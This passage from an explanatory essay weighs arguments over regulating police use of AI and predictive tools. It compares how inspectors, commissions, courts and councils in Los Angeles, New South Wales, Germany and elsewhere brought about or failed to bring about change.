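The head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that police should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso, who disagrees with much of his speech, quotes him as saying that criminals "don't have to play by any rules". This is a serious argument, because a fraud gang can start using a new program the day it comes out, and any delay harms victims. Parliament is slow, and a law written for one product may be out of date before it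 takes effect. Rowley could also cite the High Court's decision that his force's own policy on facial recognition contained enough limits.

Cardoso accepts that a new law for every tool would be impractical. She wants a regulator to enforce one general law that would cover future tools. The disagreement is therefore about whether general rules and a regulator should be in place before police expand their use of AI. The argument about criminals does little to settle this, because the rules also protect people like Robert Williams, who had committed no crime.

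Several speakers at the National Academies workshop argued more broadly for continuing to use data. Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that rejecting it entirely would be a lost opportunity. Law professor Elizabeth Joh said that critics should compare predictive tools with the alternative, which has traditionally been broad individual discretion. An officer's hunch leaves no record that an inspector can test on 600 people at once. Sarah Brayne noted that these systems also collect data about the police, such as how often they stop people in each neighbourhood, but this helps only if independent researchers or oversight bodies can see it. Renée Cummings added that a forecast carries little risk if it leads only to something like better street lighting.

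Ludwig's support was conditional. He and the session's moderator, David Weisburd, called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs are safe and effective before companies can sell them. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, wanted any such requirement weighed against the urgency of a threat.

Unlike a drug, which acts in much the same way in two hospitals, a crime forecast may work in a city where most victims call the police and fail in one where they do not. An agency could test the software once for basic faults, but each police force would still have to test it on local records and with its own officers.

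Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, suggested putting someone inside each department whose job is to ask whether a practice is effective, just or harmful. He doubted this would be enough without deeper change, because he expected departments to follow police culture over good research whenever the two conflicted.

### What came before real change

In Los Angeles and New South Wales, the outside bodies had access to the original records, which let them count things that police had not counted, and they published the results. Neither had the power to end the programme, and neither had recommended doing so. Campaigners had already made the programmes controversial, so people were waiting for the findings. The New South Wales commission also examined the programme again after its first report. If it had stopped in 2020, the police could have pointed to their revised policy as proof that they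 had fixed the problem.

Because the courts had binding power, the outcome depended less on embarrassing officials. The German court could set a deadline, and the Pasco sheriff could not postpone his trial by promising a new toolkit. But the judges had to wait for somebody to bring a case, which took a decade in Florida.

The police could most easily ignore advice when they controlled what the adviser saw and did not have to respond publicly. Bristol's residents remained uninformed despite the 2016 warning. The West Midlands committee had more influence because it published its papers, although the chief constable still made the decisions.

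These cases are well known, and people tend to write about oversight when something dramatic happens. Many inspections may have changed nothing, and some private conversations may have stopped a bad tool before anyone outside heard of it. The timing also makes it hard to tell what caused a change. Los Angeles suspended its list after the public meeting but before the inspector general reported, so the campaigners may deserve much of the credit.

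Ending a programme did not determine what would replace it. Los Angeles promised "precision policing", New South Wales began work on a new scheme for repeat offenders, and Hesse kept its software under a new law. Of the oversight bodies described here, only a council like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would automatically get to vote on a replacement before police used it.
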